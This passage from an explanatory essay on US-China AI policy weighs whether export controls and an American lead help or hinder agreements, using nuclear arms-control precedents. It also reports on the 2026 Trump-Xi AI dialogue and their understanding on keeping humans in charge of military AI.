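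History gives some support to both views of leverage. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers. But a large lead doesn't rule out an agreement, since in 1963 the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground while the United States still had several times as many warheads. It may matter more whether the agreement would freeze the weaker country's disadvantage, and a limit on AI progress would come much closer to doing that than a limit on tests.

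Bauschard's more alarming objection is that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects before the advantage became lasting. Nobody knows how likely this is, and the risk would apply to any large lead, including one that owed nothing to export controls. But it complicates the timing argument, because controls are best suited to protecting a lead that is about to become lasting, and such a lead also gives a rival the most reason to attack.

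Bauschard is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of assuming, when discussing China, that AI will stay obedient. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI before considering what they might do if they avoided those risks.

Huang calls for something more modest, talks between American and Chinese researchers, which would need no lead and no concessions on chips. The researchers could compare ways of testing a model for dangerous abilities, or warn each other about methods that had gone wrong. But they can't commit their governments to a limit on the speed of AI development, and both governments would worry about what else their researchers might reveal.

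### What have Trump and Xi agreed about AI?

The two governments began to cooperate in autumn 2026, while the United States was tightening its controls. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

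The White House called the U.S.-China dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xinhua's list still uses the term "AI".

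In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

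The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on remote access took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

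China did not walk away from the meeting over a rule that threatened its companies' access to Nvidia chips, which is some evidence against the claim that restrictions make cooperation impossible. But the things the two countries agreed on were easy. Neither gave up any AI ability it was known to want, and neither accepted inspections or a limit on the speed of its research, both of which a pacing agreement would need. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
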